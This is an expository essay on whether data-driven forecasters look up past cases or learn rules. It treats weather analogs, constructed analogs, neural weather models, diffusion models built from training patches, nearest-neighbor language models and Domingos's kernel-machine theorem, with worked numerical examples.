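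Platzer and colleagues estimate how far away the analogs in a given archive will be, rather than how long a forecaster must wait for one. On average, the distance to the k-th nearest analog is roughly proportional to (k/N)<sup>1/D</sup>, where N is the number of states in the archive and D is the dimension. With two dimensions, the thirtieth analog is about 5.5 times as far away as the nearest, but with 30 dimensions it is only 12 percent farther. Because the nearest past state is then barely closer than the next few dozen, and none of them is close, a forecaster loses little by blending them.

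### What the count means for neural weather models

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite van den Dool's figure as one reason people long doubted that weather could be forecast from data alone. They used ERA5 data at a resolution of about 100 kilometers to train a neural weather model based on Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They count a forecast as skillful while its *anomaly correlation* is above 0.6, and the model's forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed skillful for 9.1 days. Anomaly correlation measures how well the forecast departures from normal conditions line up with the observed ones, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

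Copying whole states cannot produce that result from about four decades of data. The best pair of winter maps that Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis found differed by 47 percent of the distance between unrelated maps, which corresponds to an anomaly correlation of about 0.78. If the difference grew by 10 percent a day, close to the rate Lorenz measured for his best pairs, the correlation would fall to 0.6 after about three days. This rough estimate favors copying because it uses the best pair in the whole record, while a forecaster needs a match for whatever today's map happens to be. The most distant pair that Liddle and colleagues accepted would have had a correlation slightly below 0.6 before the forecast began.

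The estimate applies only to copying one complete state. Averaging several analogs would score better. A system that matches each region separately, or combines parts of different cases, needs a much shorter archive.

No published study seems to have compared analog forecasts of the global weather, made from a modern archive, with neural or numerical models on the same dates. Such a comparison would be better than an estimate. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) set up a standard dataset and scores for comparing weather models trained on ERA5. Its baselines were linear regression, deep learning and physical models. Adding an analog forecast would show how much of a neural model's skill a plain search of the same archive can reproduce.

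Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the skill of neural models to the absence from reanalysis, their training data, of the smallest and fastest motions, where errors grow most quickly. They tested this idea on a system with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval. Similarly, the official version of Pangu-Weather that steps 24 hours at a time was skillful for 9.3 days, while the one that steps one hour at a time was skillful for 2.0 days.

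Leaving out detail also makes analogs easier to find. In another model with slow and fast variables, Cecconi and colleagues measured an effective dimension of about 10 for close matches but only about 3 for loose ones, because a loose match depends almost entirely on the slow variables. In principle, coarse data could therefore help a lookup as well as a learned rule. But it does not make copying work for the hemisphere. Maps of pressure heights already leave out most small-scale weather, and the searches that found only mediocre analogs used such maps.

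### The same count for text

Cecconi and colleagues stress that the difficulty affects any method that relies on how often sequences of states occur in a record, not just analog forecasting. A language model that predicted the next token purely by counting what followed the same words in its training text would be one such method.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>47</sup>, possible strings of ten tokens. Llama 2's training text had 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> tokens, so it contained at most that many ten-token strings. Many developers no longer publish the size of their training text, but even a corpus fifty times as large would contain at most one in 10<sup>33</sup> of the possible strings. Llama 2's text was long enough to contain every possible pair of tokens 800 times, but it could contain at most 1.6 percent of the possible three-token strings.

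This calculation exaggerates the problem, because almost all of those strings are gibberish. Most combinations of values in a weather state are also physically impossible, and van den Dool allowed for this by using the effective dimension in place of the number of values. The figure of 10<sup>47</sup> has no such correction. If only 20 tokens were plausible at each step, there would be about 10<sup>13</sup> strings of ten tokens, five times the number of tokens in Llama 2's training text. There would still be about 10<sup>39</sup> strings of 30 tokens, about the length of a long sentence.

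Text also repeats very unevenly. Common phrases, legal boilerplate and famous quotations occur many thousands of times, so a lookup could complete them easily, but most long sentences occur only once. Nicolis found a similar unevenness in return times, where one part of the record is well covered and another is almost empty.

The count therefore shows that a language model cannot rely on exact matches for long passages, but it is much less informative about approximate retrieval. The tolerance ε has no agreed equivalent in text, because two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing, or differ only by the word "not" and mean the opposite. Without such an equivalent, nobody can compute an effective dimension for text as meteorologists do for weather maps, or work out how much text a near match would require.

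### How the error should fall as the archive grows

For weather, the argument leads to a testable prediction. The distance to the nearest analog shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−1/D</sup>, where N is the number of states in the archive and D is the number of dimensions. The error of a copied forecast shrinks at about the same rate as long as the analogs are fairly close. Halving the error therefore requires 2<sup>D</sup> times as many states, which is 8 times as many when D is 3 but about a billion times when D is 30. Fitting a straight line to the analogs, as in the locally linear method, makes the error fall with the square of the distance, or as N<sup>−2/D</sup>. When D is 30, a tenfold larger archive would then reduce the error by 14 percent, compared with 7 percent for copying.

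In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the error of five neural weather models fell during training, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020. The squared error followed a power law, with exponents from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora. GraphCast's exponent was 0.36 and AIFS's was 0.46. Halving the exponents to compare them with the analog prediction, which is not for squared error, gives a range of 0.17 to 0.26.

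An exponent in that range would imply an effective dimension of only 4 to 6 if these networks were copying whole states, or 8 to 12 if they were fitting straight lines. Van den Dool's estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> years corresponds to about 32 components when each matches with probability 0.1. The networks therefore seem to improve much faster than a lookup could.

The comparison is unfair, though, because Yu and colleagues counted the samples a model processed during training, not the number of different states in the archive. Their exponents describe how quickly a network learns from examples. An analog forecaster has no training phase, so repeating the archive would not change its forecasts.

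Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, studied repeated training on the same archive. They used hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016, roughly 330,000 states. Models of up to 457 million parameters improved predictably with more computation, even when training took several passes through the data. A model with 204 million parameters beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast and matched GraphCast.

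They then trained two larger models, with 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, for about 6 and 14 passes over the data. Both were less accurate than the trend predicted. The gap between their error on the training data and their higher error on new data kept widening, and techniques that narrowed it did not restore the predicted accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues consider the finite archive the most likely cause. Unlike a simple search, a network can evidently learn more from a second or third pass over the same states, but it eventually runs out of new information. This is consistent with the network either estimating a rule from limited examples or storing a compressed version of them.

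*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares versions of AIFS whose initial training covered 1979 to 2022 or only 1993 to 2022. Leaving out the first 14 years made no difference to forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere and only a small difference for the Southern. ECMWF then trained both versions further on 2016 to 2022, which probably hid some of the effect. But the error of a whole-state lookup with 30 dimensions would also have risen by only about 1 percent. Little or no improvement from a longer archive is therefore weak evidence for or against copying, though a steep improvement would count against it.

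Extending the archive backwards is no better as a test, because older data are worse. Few satellite observations constrain the reanalysis before 1979. In *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (2024), a study of models that correct regional climate simulations, training only on pre-1979 data made the results substantially worse. Adding the early years to the later ones increased the bias, although more training data generally improved the representation of extremes.

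Simulations avoid this problem, since they can supply any number of years of equal quality. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used a neural model trained on reanalysis to generate thousands of years of artificial climate, then trained a second network on that data to forecast weeks ahead. When the second network trained on 11,000 years instead of 40, its error in predicting surface temperature four weeks ahead, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, fell by 14 percent. This score compares the whole range of outcomes in a forecast with what happened.

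A 14 percent improvement from 275 times as much data would imply an effective dimension of about 37, close to the value for the hemisphere, if all the error were avoidable. Four weeks ahead, however, much of the error comes from weather that no method could predict, and a longer archive doesn't reduce that part. The avoidable part must have fallen by more than 14 percent, but nobody knows by how much, so the result doesn't show that the network is an analog forecaster.

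The same study also found that 40 years' worth of randomly drawn states trained the network better than 100 continuous years of them. An analog forecaster would also benefit, because randomly drawn states are less alike than states from consecutive days and so cover more of the attractor.

A more informative experiment would use forecasts one day ahead, where little of the error is unavoidable. Researchers could train the same network on 10, 100 and 1,000 simulated years, and run an analog forecast from the same archives. With 30 dimensions, the error of copied forecasts should fall by about 7 percent with each tenfold increase in the archive. If the network's error fell by half, the network could not be copying whole states, though it might still be looking up smaller pieces of them.

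## Forecasts built from parts of several past cases

No archive of real weather will ever contain a close match for a whole hemisphere, but a forecaster can combine several past cases instead. Van den Dool, who made the estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> years, devised two ways to do this. In 1989 he matched one small region at a time and let each region's forecast come from a different past day. In 1994 he proposed adding and subtracting many past maps until the total resembled today's map. This second method is the same calculation as a simple dynamical model.

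### One region at a time

By 1989 forecasters had practically given up on analogs for short-range forecasts. Van den Dool argued that a 12-hour forecast for a single place depends only on the weather around it, because distant weather cannot arrive in time. He found that a past map had to resemble today's only within about 900 kilometers of the target. Air covers that distance in 12 hours at 75 kilometers an hour, an ordinary winter wind speed a few kilometers up. The forecaster searches the archive for days that match within this circle, notes what happened at its center 12 hours later, and repeats the search for the next point.

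Van den Dool made 3,000 winter forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height over West Virginia and compared them with *persistence*, the forecast that nothing will change, which is hard to beat at short range. An analog had to be within about 40 meters of the present map to beat persistence, and a 15-year archive almost always contained one. The analogs initially differed from the present map by 33 meters on average, less than half the difference between the best pair of hemispheric maps that Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis found.

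When he averaged the five best analogs, the typical error was 52 meters and the anomaly correlation was 0.95. That correlation overstates the method's skill, since most of today's departure from normal will still be there in 12 hours. The correlation between forecast and observed changes, a harder test, was 0.77. Averaging did not pull the forecasts towards normal weather, presumably because all five analogs were close.

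Locality helps because fewer quantities must match at once. Suppose a hemisphere has 30 independent components, three in each of ten regions, and each has a 0.1 chance of matching. Finding a match for all 30 at once takes about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> past states, but finding one for a single region takes only about 3,000, and all ten regions can use the same 3,000. Fifteen winters of twice-daily maps contain about 2,700 states, so van den Dool's success is roughly what one would expect if the flow inside his circle had about three independent quantities at that tolerance. Searching each region separately also makes many more forecasts possible, since choosing one of 3,000 states for each of ten regions gives about 6 × 10<sup>34</sup> combinations.

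Pieces from different days may not fit together. Van den Dool tested this on a map of 25 points covering about 2,000 by 2,000 kilometers of eastern North America, with different analogs at each point. The combined map looked like a real weather map, and over a large set of such maps the forecast height gradients, which largely determine the wind, had some skill. The overlap of the circles probably helped. If the points formed a five-by-five grid, neighbors were about 500 kilometers apart and their circles shared roughly two thirds of their area, so their analogs were chosen to match nearly the same pattern.

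A 24-hour forecast would need a circle of about twice the radius and four times the area, which is much harder to match. Van den Dool instead took a second 12-hour step by searching for matches to his own forecast maps, and his margin over persistence grew. Numerical models also calculate each new value mostly from nearby points and then repeat the step.

### Adding and subtracting past maps

A constructed analog is a weighted sum of past maps that matches today's map as closely as possible. Applying the same weights to the maps that followed each of those past maps gives the forecast. Some weights can be negative, and unlike those in an ordinary average, they need not add up to one.

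Van den Dool used this method in December 1997, during one of the strongest El Niños on record, to forecast ocean temperatures in the central Pacific. *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST* uses the main patterns of global ocean temperature over the four preceding seasons as predictors and gives each of about 40 earlier years a weight. The largest positive weight went to 1987 and the largest negative ones to 1975 and 1973. A warm event had peaked in 1972 and turned cold by the summer of 1973, the reverse of what happened in 1997. The negative weight reverses that sequence, so it counts as a precedent. The method forecast a rapid return to normal by late spring and below-normal temperatures the following winter, which is broadly what happened. One good forecast is weak evidence, but van den Dool also reports that the method's record was competitive with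 those of other statistical methods and dynamical models.

Van den Dool, Huang and Fan (2003), in *Performance and analysis of the constructed analogue method*, applied the method to soil moisture in 102 regions of the United States. They reproduced the map for the end of April 2000 with a weighted sum of the maps for the 66 Aprils from 1932 to 1997. Every weight was between -0.20 and 0.20, so no single year was a good match, but the sum agreed with the April 2000 map to within a few millimeters, while soil moisture typically departs from normal by about 50 millimeters. They had first reduced each map to its 30 leading patterns. Infinitely many sets of 66 weights can match 30 patterns, so they used ridging, a technique that favors small weights.

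They then constructed a May map with a round patch of wet soil in the southern Great Plains and normal soil moisture everywhere else, "a situation that never occurred (and never will)". The method forecast extra rain in June, about one standard deviation above normal, almost all of it downwind of the patch. This is physically reasonable, but there are no observations to check it against. When the method started from real conditions, its forecasts a month ahead had a correlation of about 0.6 with observed soil moisture but barely 0.1 with observed rainfall, so the rain forecast in this experiment deserves little confidence.

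### The same forecast from a fitted model

The past states form the columns of a matrix X<sub>0</sub>, and their successors, in the same order, form the columns of X<sub>1</sub>. Given the present state x, the forecaster wants weights a that make X<sub>0</sub>a as close as possible to x. The least-squares solution is a = X<sub>0</sub>⁺x, where X<sub>0</sub>⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of X<sub>0</sub>, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that have none. If several sets of weights fit equally well, this formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. Applying the weights to the successors gives the forecast X<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>0</sub>⁺x).

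Another forecaster assumes that the next state is Ax for some fixed matrix A, and fits A to the same archive by least squares. Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, give the solution as A = X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>0</sub>⁺. Dynamic mode decomposition, a method from fluid mechanics, uses this matrix to describe how patterns in a flow grow, decay and oscillate. The second forecaster's prediction is (X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>0</sub>⁺)x, which is identical to the first forecaster's X<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>0</sub>⁺x) because matrix multiplication is associative.

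Suppose the true rule is y = 2x and the archive holds 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6. The new value is x = 10.

- The nearest case is 3, so copying gives 6. Blending cannot give more than 6 either.
- The constructed analog uses the weights 10/14, 20/14 and 30/14. The weighted sum of the stored inputs is (10 + 40 + 90)/14 = 10, as required, and the weighted sum of the successors is (20 + 80 + 180)/14 = 20.
- The fitted linear model has the slope (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6)/(1² + 2² + 3²) = 28/14 = 2, and 2 × 10 = 20.

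The constructed analog gets the right answer for an input more than three times larger than any in its archive, only by looking up stored cases and adding them in proportion. The forecaster can keep the three cases and work out new weights each time, or keep the number 2 and throw the cases away. The outputs are the same either way, so the question of whether this method performs a lookup or applies a rule has no answer. Some theorists claim that lookup and rule are also approximately the same in trained neural networks.

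Meteorologists had used constructed analogs for almost two decades, describing the method as distinct from linear regression, before *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* (Tippett and DelSole, 2013) showed that the standard versions of the two give identical forecasts. The methods had seemed different because a forecaster using constructed analogs chooses the weights without looking at the successors. Van den Dool, Huang and Fan had concluded from this that the method "cannot possibly be over-fitting", meaning that it could not mistake accidents of the record for real relationships. But the matrix X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>0</sub>⁺ is the one that fits the successors best, even when the forecaster finds it this way. In Tippett and DelSole's El Niño example, adding predictors produced erratic forecasts with little skill, as overfitting normally does. They also showed that two versions of the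 method correspond to ridge regression and principal component regression, which are standard remedies for overfitting. Van den Dool's ridging and his reduction of maps to leading patterns seem to have served the same purpose.

Tu and colleagues prove that if no past state is a weighted sum of the others, the fitted matrix reproduces every recorded successor exactly, even when the true dynamics are nonlinear. Each state in GraphCast's training record has thousands of times more values than the record has states, so the states almost certainly meet this condition. A linear model could therefore reproduce the whole record without error, although the atmosphere is not linear, so a perfect score on the training data would not show whether a model had the right rule.

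### Where a weighted sum fails

Constructed analogs can be far off when the rule is not linear, as with the map x → 4x(1−x). With an archive of 0.30→0.84, 0.40→0.96 and 0.50→1.00, any linear rule that fits the first and last cases gives 0.92 for 0.40, because 0.40 is midway between their inputs. The recorded successor is 0.96, so no linear rule fits all three cases. For x = 0.42 the constructed analog gives 0.954, fairly close to the true 0.974, but for x = 0.90 it gives 2.04, when the true value is 0.36.

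The El Niño forecast depended on the same assumption, because reversing the sign of a cold event's anomalies gives a warm event only if the two are mirror images. Van den Dool expected constructed analogs to do well as long as the linear construction did not "compromise the physics of the system too much".

One remedy is the locally linear method, which Platzer and colleagues point out is equivalent to the constructed analog when every case has equal weight. Giving nearby cases more weight lets the fit follow the curve, but only where there are nearby cases. At x = 0.90, the line through the two nearest cases still gives 1.16.

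The other remedy is to store more variables. Because 4x(1−x) equals 4x − 4x², the rule is linear in x and x² together. The forecaster can therefore record both for each case and look for weights that reproduce 0.90 and its square, 0.81. Weights of −6 on the first case and 5.4 on the third do so, and they give the correct forecast, −6 × 0.84 + 5.4 × 1.00 = 0.36, even though all three stored inputs were 0.50 or less. But weights this large magnify errors. An error of 0.01 in the recorded 0.84 would change the forecast by 0.06.

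Tu and colleagues connect fitted matrices of this kind to the *Koopman operator*, which describes any dynamical system, even a nonlinear one, by a linear rule acting on functions of the state. But the exact description generally needs infinitely many functions. In the example one extra function was enough, but the forecaster had to know which one. Training adjusts the many functions a neural network computes from its input, so it may find useful ones that nobody thought to supply.

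### One rule for every location

Local matching also lets a forecaster use weather from other places. A storm that crossed Poland in 1987 may be a better guide to today's weather over West Virginia than anything West Virginia has recorded. Searching 100 separate regions makes the archive 100 times as large. The nearest analog would then be about 4.6 times closer with three independent quantities to match, but only 14 percent closer with 30. This helps only where the regions obey the same rule with the same surroundings. The equations of motion are the same everywhere, but the effect of the Earth's rotation changes with latitude, and the Appalachians affect weather over West Virginia but not over Poland.

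A convolutional neural network computes each output from a small window of nearby inputs and uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns in one part of a picture applies to the rest. GraphCast also uses the same weights throughout its grid, though its inputs include the latitude and terrain of each point. Training on all regions at once is one reason a network might forecast a storm heavier than any in the local record, as in Dubai in 2024.

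### Pictures assembled from training patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out how these networks use their training pictures. A *diffusion model* generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train the model by adding noise to real pictures and having the network estimate how to change each pixel to get back towards the original.

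A network that did this perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. The ideal estimate pulls the noisy picture towards every training picture, with weights proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to a training picture (rescaled to allow for the noise) and σ is the amount of noise left. If two training pictures are at distances 3 and 4, the nearer one has 55 percent of the weight when σ is 4 and 97 percent when σ is 1. The pull moves the noisy picture closer to the nearer one, and the process ends on a single training picture. This amounts to blending analogs with a tolerance that shrinks to zero.

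Diffusion models do generate new pictures, so something must keep them from the ideal solution. Kamb and Ganguli propose two restrictions that are built into convolutional networks. Under *locality*, each pixel's update depends only on a window around that pixel. Under *translational equivariance*, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then calculate the best estimate a network could make under these restrictions, without training one.

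With equivariance alone, the result is a training picture shifted sideways or up and down. With locality alone, each part of the picture follows the training picture that best matches it at that position, and distant parts can follow different ones. With both, a patch can come from any position in any training picture. When the process finishes, each pixel has the value at the center of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Van den Dool's method is nearly the same, matching a circle of weather but taking the value at its center 12 hours later.

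Kamb and Ganguli give a minimal example with two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. The ideal model could produce only those two pictures, while the local model can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority color of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

To test the theory, they trained two common convolutional designs, ResNet and UNet, on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They set the window size by measuring how far around each pixel the trained networks looked. This distance was large at first and shrank to less than about five pixels near the end. It was the only thing they adjusted to fit the networks. They then started the theory and the network from the same noise and compared the finished pictures. The median r², which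 would be 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across designs and datasets. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures for the best design on each dataset, including 0.95 for everyday objects, where the detailed comparison gives 0.90.)

The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. By the time these details form, each pixel depends only on its immediate surroundings, so part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are. Matching individual errors is stronger evidence for the theory than matching average quality, because many mechanisms could produce plausible trousers.

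A version of the theory with fixed positions fitted the UNet better on faces. The UNet's window can cover the whole picture, so its output can depend on each pixel's position, and eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places in this dataset.

The theory fits much less well when the network includes *self-attention*, which lets every location use information from every other and so breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unmodified theory with a published UNet with self-attention on 100 pictures of everyday objects, and the median r² fell to 0.77. A baseline that could only reproduce whole training pictures scored 0.48, so some of the agreement probably comes from broad features that any method would share when it starts from the same noise. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to turn part of the theory's patchwork into a recognizable object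 and smooth the background. In others, it produced a coherent picture that looked little like the prediction. Many diffusion models use attention, and Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative account of what it adds.

*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the patch theory and notes that one still has to specify the patch size. In fluid mechanics, *Patched Flow Matching* (2026) describes a generator that reconstructs the pressure on a wall from a few sensors. It divides the pressure field into patches, applies one shared network to each, and adds up the results, shifting the grid of patches at random. Because the design imposes locality from the start, it cannot show whether an unrestricted network would also work from patches. Kamb and Ganguli's theory does not carry over directly to GraphCast, which is not a diffusion model and can pass information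 over long distances within a single six-hour step.

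## What it means to say a language model retrieves

Kamb and Ganguli could predict individual pictures because their theory specifies what a diffusion model stores, what counts as a match and how the matching pieces combine. Critics who say that language models retrieve their answers are seldom this specific. Some mean that the models retrieve sequences of words, others that they retrieve something closer to small computer programs.

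### Three versions of the claim

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An *n-gram model* looks at the last n − 1 tokens and predicts the next one by counting what followed the same tokens in its training text. Suppose that text is "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and the model looks at the last two tokens. After "on the", it gives "mat" and "sofa" a probability of one half each. It can therefore write "the cat sat on the sofa", which is not in the training text, and given the start of the first sentence, it recovers the original ending only half the time.

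Kambhampati calls what a language model does *approximate retrieval*. A database uses an index to return a stored record exactly, but a language model rebuilds a continuation token by token from probabilities, so it cannot guarantee an exact copy of anything in its training text. Even if it gave the right token a probability of 0.99 at every step, it would reproduce a 100-token passage in full only about 37 percent of the time. Kambhampati thinks this explains both the models' apparent creativity and their invented facts. He used the phrase "universal approximate retrieval" in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM and added the contrast with databases later.

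A language model blends when it pools what followed "on the" in several sentences, and recombines when it joins the start of one sentence to the end of another. Kambhampati's claim includes both. He denies that the models copy reliably, and says they have almost as much trouble memorizing as people do.

By his count, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model. Almost every prompt of that length is new, so a table of counts would have no entry for it. Plain n-gram models avoid this problem by using only the last few tokens. A language model uses much more of the prompt, so it must treat some different contexts as alike. Calling this "approximate retrieval" lets us predict very little until we know which contexts those are.

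Kambhampati mainly asks whether the models can do "principled reasoning", such as working out a plan by a provably correct procedure. He argues that spotting a pattern that usually gives the answer doesn't count unless one can also establish that the answer is right. He compares testing the models to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round, which now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. To test GPT-4, he disguised the names of objects and actions in planning puzzles, and its scores fell sharply.

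Whether a system retrieves its answers is a separate question from whether those answers are guaranteed to be correct. Looking up a product in a complete multiplication table always gives the right answer, while a numerical weather model computes its forecasts from equations and is often wrong. A language model's mistakes are therefore better evidence that its answers aren't guaranteed than that it retrieves them.

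Bender and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021. They claimed that a model stitches together linguistic forms, which is a claim about recombining, and that it does so without any reference to meaning. The second claim does not depend on how the model arrives at its words. A pocket calculator, for example, follows the exact rules of arithmetic without any access to what the numbers stand for. So an experiment showing that a language model follows a rule would count against the claim about stitching but not the claim about meaning.

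Chollet (2023), in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, gives the account of retrieval that is least like copying. He starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and placed words that occur together near each other. Its developers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Chollet argues that language models contain millions of far more complicated operations of this sort, which he calls vector programs, and that a prompt works like a search query. When a user asks for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "in the style of" selects the program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs.

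Chollet describes the store as continuous. Any two programs have intermediate programs between them, so users can retrieve more than the developers put in, though some of it will be wrong or meaningless. Moving between stored programs is blending, and applying a stored program to a new input is recombining. But a program that gives the plural of any noun is as much a rule as the pattern for "twice" in SCAN, so Chollet concedes much of what the critics' opponents want to show.

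Chollet denies that the models understand a request. If they did, he argues, users would not have to search for the best wording, since "rewrite" and "rephrase" ask for the same thing. The need to search is decent evidence that the wording partly determines which program runs. It is weaker evidence against understanding, because people also answer differently when someone rewords a question. Chollet presents the database as one mental model among several.

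### A language model with a searchable memory

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that literally searches stored text, so anyone can read the passages it finds. They started with an ordinary trained model of 247 million parameters and ran it once more over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At every position they saved the *context vector* (1,024 numbers that the network computes from the text so far) and the token that came next. The saved context corresponds to an analog in weather forecasting, and the next token to its successor.

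To continue a new text, the system computes its context vector and finds the k nearest vectors in the store. Let d<sub>i</sub> be the squared distance to neighbor i. The probability of a token y according to the neighbors is

p<sub>near</sub>(y) = (sum of exp(−d<sub>i</sub>) over the neighbors that y followed) / (sum of exp(−d<sub>i</sub>) over all k neighbors)

The system then mixes this with the original model's own probability:

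p(y) = λ p<sub>near</sub>(y) + (1 − λ) p<sub>model</sub>(y)

Suppose three neighbors have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 and are followed by "mat", "sofa" and "mat". Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so p<sub>near</sub> is 0.76 for "mat" and 0.24 for "sofa". If the model alone gives "mat" 0.30 and λ is 0.25, the final probability of "mat" is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.41. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 neighbors and found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia.

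The results are measured by *perplexity*, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16.

| Model trained on | Store searched | Tested on | Model alone | With lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 103 million tokens | The same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books, 0.7 billion tokens | The same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
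| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the third row, the small model with a large store also beat a model trained on all 3 billion tokens, which scored 15.17. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than learning what comes next. In the last row, a store of books closed about 60 percent of the gap between a model trained on Wikipedia and one trained on books.

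The lookup helped most with names, facts and sentences that occur nearly word for word in the training text. One test passage said that a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s had made a significant impact on the development of the sport. The model alone gave "development" a probability of 0.124. The neighbors gave it 0.998, in effect copying it from another passage about the same team that used almost the same words. Other stored contexts also ended in "impact on the", but they were about different subjects and received almost no weight.

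Adding nearest-neighbor search over learned context vectors to the original model improved perplexity by 1.9 points on the Wikipedia validation text, while adding a plain n-gram model improved it by only 0.2. The learned vectors were essential because they capture similarity that is mostly lost when counting matching words.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tried to put the store inside the network by training it without *dropout*, the usual practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, which discourages memorization. The network eventually predicted every token of its training text perfectly, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the normal model. Mixing the two models lowered the normal model's perplexity by only 0.1 points. A network can therefore memorize its whole training text and still retrieve poorly, because it has not learned which new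 contexts resemble the stored ones.

Some of the gain had little to do with retrieval. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the network's internal representations recovered 55 percent of the improvement without any search. Approximate searches also worked better than exact ones, perhaps because their small errors keep the system from relying too heavily on individual cases.

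Lower perplexity did not bring better reasoning either. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested nearest-neighbor language models on 22 datasets. They could do better on tasks that depend on memory, but they struggled with reasoning, and their correct answers often came from chance associations. One would expect this from blending next tokens. For "Anna had 17 apples and gave away 9, so now she has", the nearest stored contexts are mostly problems with different numbers, and the tokens that followed them are the answers to those problems.

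If ordinary language models solved such problems by the same kind of lookup, adding more lookup should help. But this test is weak, because the stores held at most 610 million tokens and the base models, with seven to eight billion parameters, had probably trained on far more text. A larger store might contain closer cases.

### Every trained network as a weighted sum of its examples

The nearest-neighbor model keeps its cases in a separate file. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, claims that ordinary networks also match each new input against their training examples, even though they keep no such file. A *kernel machine* predicts with the formula

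y = Σ a<sub>i</sub> K(x, x<sub>i</sub>) + b

where x is the new input, the x<sub>i</sub> are training examples and K, the *kernel*, measures how similar two inputs are. The numbers a<sub>i</sub> and b come from training. The weight exp(−d) in the nearest-neighbor language model is a kernel too.

The argument begins with *gradient descent*, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. The gradient of the network's output for a given input lists how much the output would change if each parameter increased slightly. If two inputs have similar gradients, a change in the parameters that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. Domingos measures this similarity with the dot product of the two gradients, which he calls the tangent kernel, K<sub>t</sub>(x, x<sub>i</sub>).

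When the training steps are infinitely small, the output for x changes at the rate

dy/dt = −Σ e<sub>i</sub> K<sub>t</sub>(x, x<sub>i</sub>)

For squared error, e<sub>i</sub> is the network's current output for example i minus the right answer. If the output is too low for an example that resembles x, training on that example also raises the output for x. The final prediction is the network's initial output plus the changes contributed by each training example, summed over training. Domingos then rewrites each example's contribution as a similarity (the tangent kernel summed over training) times a weight a<sub>i</sub> that depends on the errors.

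The model y = wx, starting from w = 0 and trained on 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6, predicts 20 for x = 10. The three examples contribute 10/7, 40/7 and 90/7 to that prediction. A constructed analog gets the same three contributions from the same cases, so the fact that a network's prediction is a weighted sum of its training cases does not settle whether the network has learned a rule.

The theorem requires a network whose output and error change smoothly with its parameters, and training steps small enough for the parameters to follow a nearly smooth path. Domingos considers the smooth path a good approximation in practice. He also covers training on random batches of examples, but leaves the proof open for variants of gradient descent such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Developers of large language models generally use such variants.

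Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for training steps of ordinary size, although for most error measures the result is a collection of kernel machines instead of one. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that the theorem also holds when the step size changes during training.

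A more serious objection is that the weights a<sub>i</sub> in Domingos's formula depend on the new input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine fixes its weights during training and uses the same ones for every input. If the weights can change with x, the formula by itself excludes almost nothing, because choosing a suitable weight for each x could reproduce any function from a single training example. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), it is a matter of discussion whether the result is still a kernel machine or something more general. Domingos's theorem does have content, because it specifies the weights exactly. But computing them requires the training examples and the state of the network throughout training, while the network itself predicts from its final parameters alone.

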